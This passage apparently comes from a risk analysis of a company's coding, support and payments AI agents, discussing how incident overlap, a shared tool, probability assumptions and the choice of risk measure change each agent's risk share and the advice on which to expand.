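Coding ranks first in every row. Support overtakes payments when more than about 81% of coding incidents also affect support. Once that overlap exceeds about 35%, support earns less on its share than the company earns on its total, so the company should stop expanding support. The advice to expand coding and hold back payments is the same in every row.

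Suppose the shared tool causes all the joint incidents in the lower two rows. Fixing it would reduce the total by 24.1 if half of the coding incidents also affect support, and by 48.2 if all of them do. If the incidents are independent, the fix would not reduce the total. No agent's share shows this reduction, so the company has to list the tool as a source and calculate its with-without contribution.

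Other assumptions matter more than the dependence between agents. If the chance of a payments incident is 2% instead of 1%, and the incidents are independent, the payments agent's share rises to 40.0 and coding's falls to 37.0, so payments comes first. A company can't easily tell a 1% annual chance from a 2% one. The ranking also depends on the measure. Payments has by far the largest share of ES over the worst 1% of years, but support has the largest expected loss. The company should choose its measure before it sees the shares, or managers will argue for whichever one favours their agent.

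The most useful next step is to measure how often the coding and support agents fail together. The company could estimate this from minor faults, which are much more common than serious incidents. If 40 minor coding faults occurred in a year and 20 of them also affected support, the overlap would be 50%, well above the 35% at which the advice changes. Serious incidents may overlap more or less often than minor ones, so the company should also disable or corrupt the tool in a test environment and see which agents fail.
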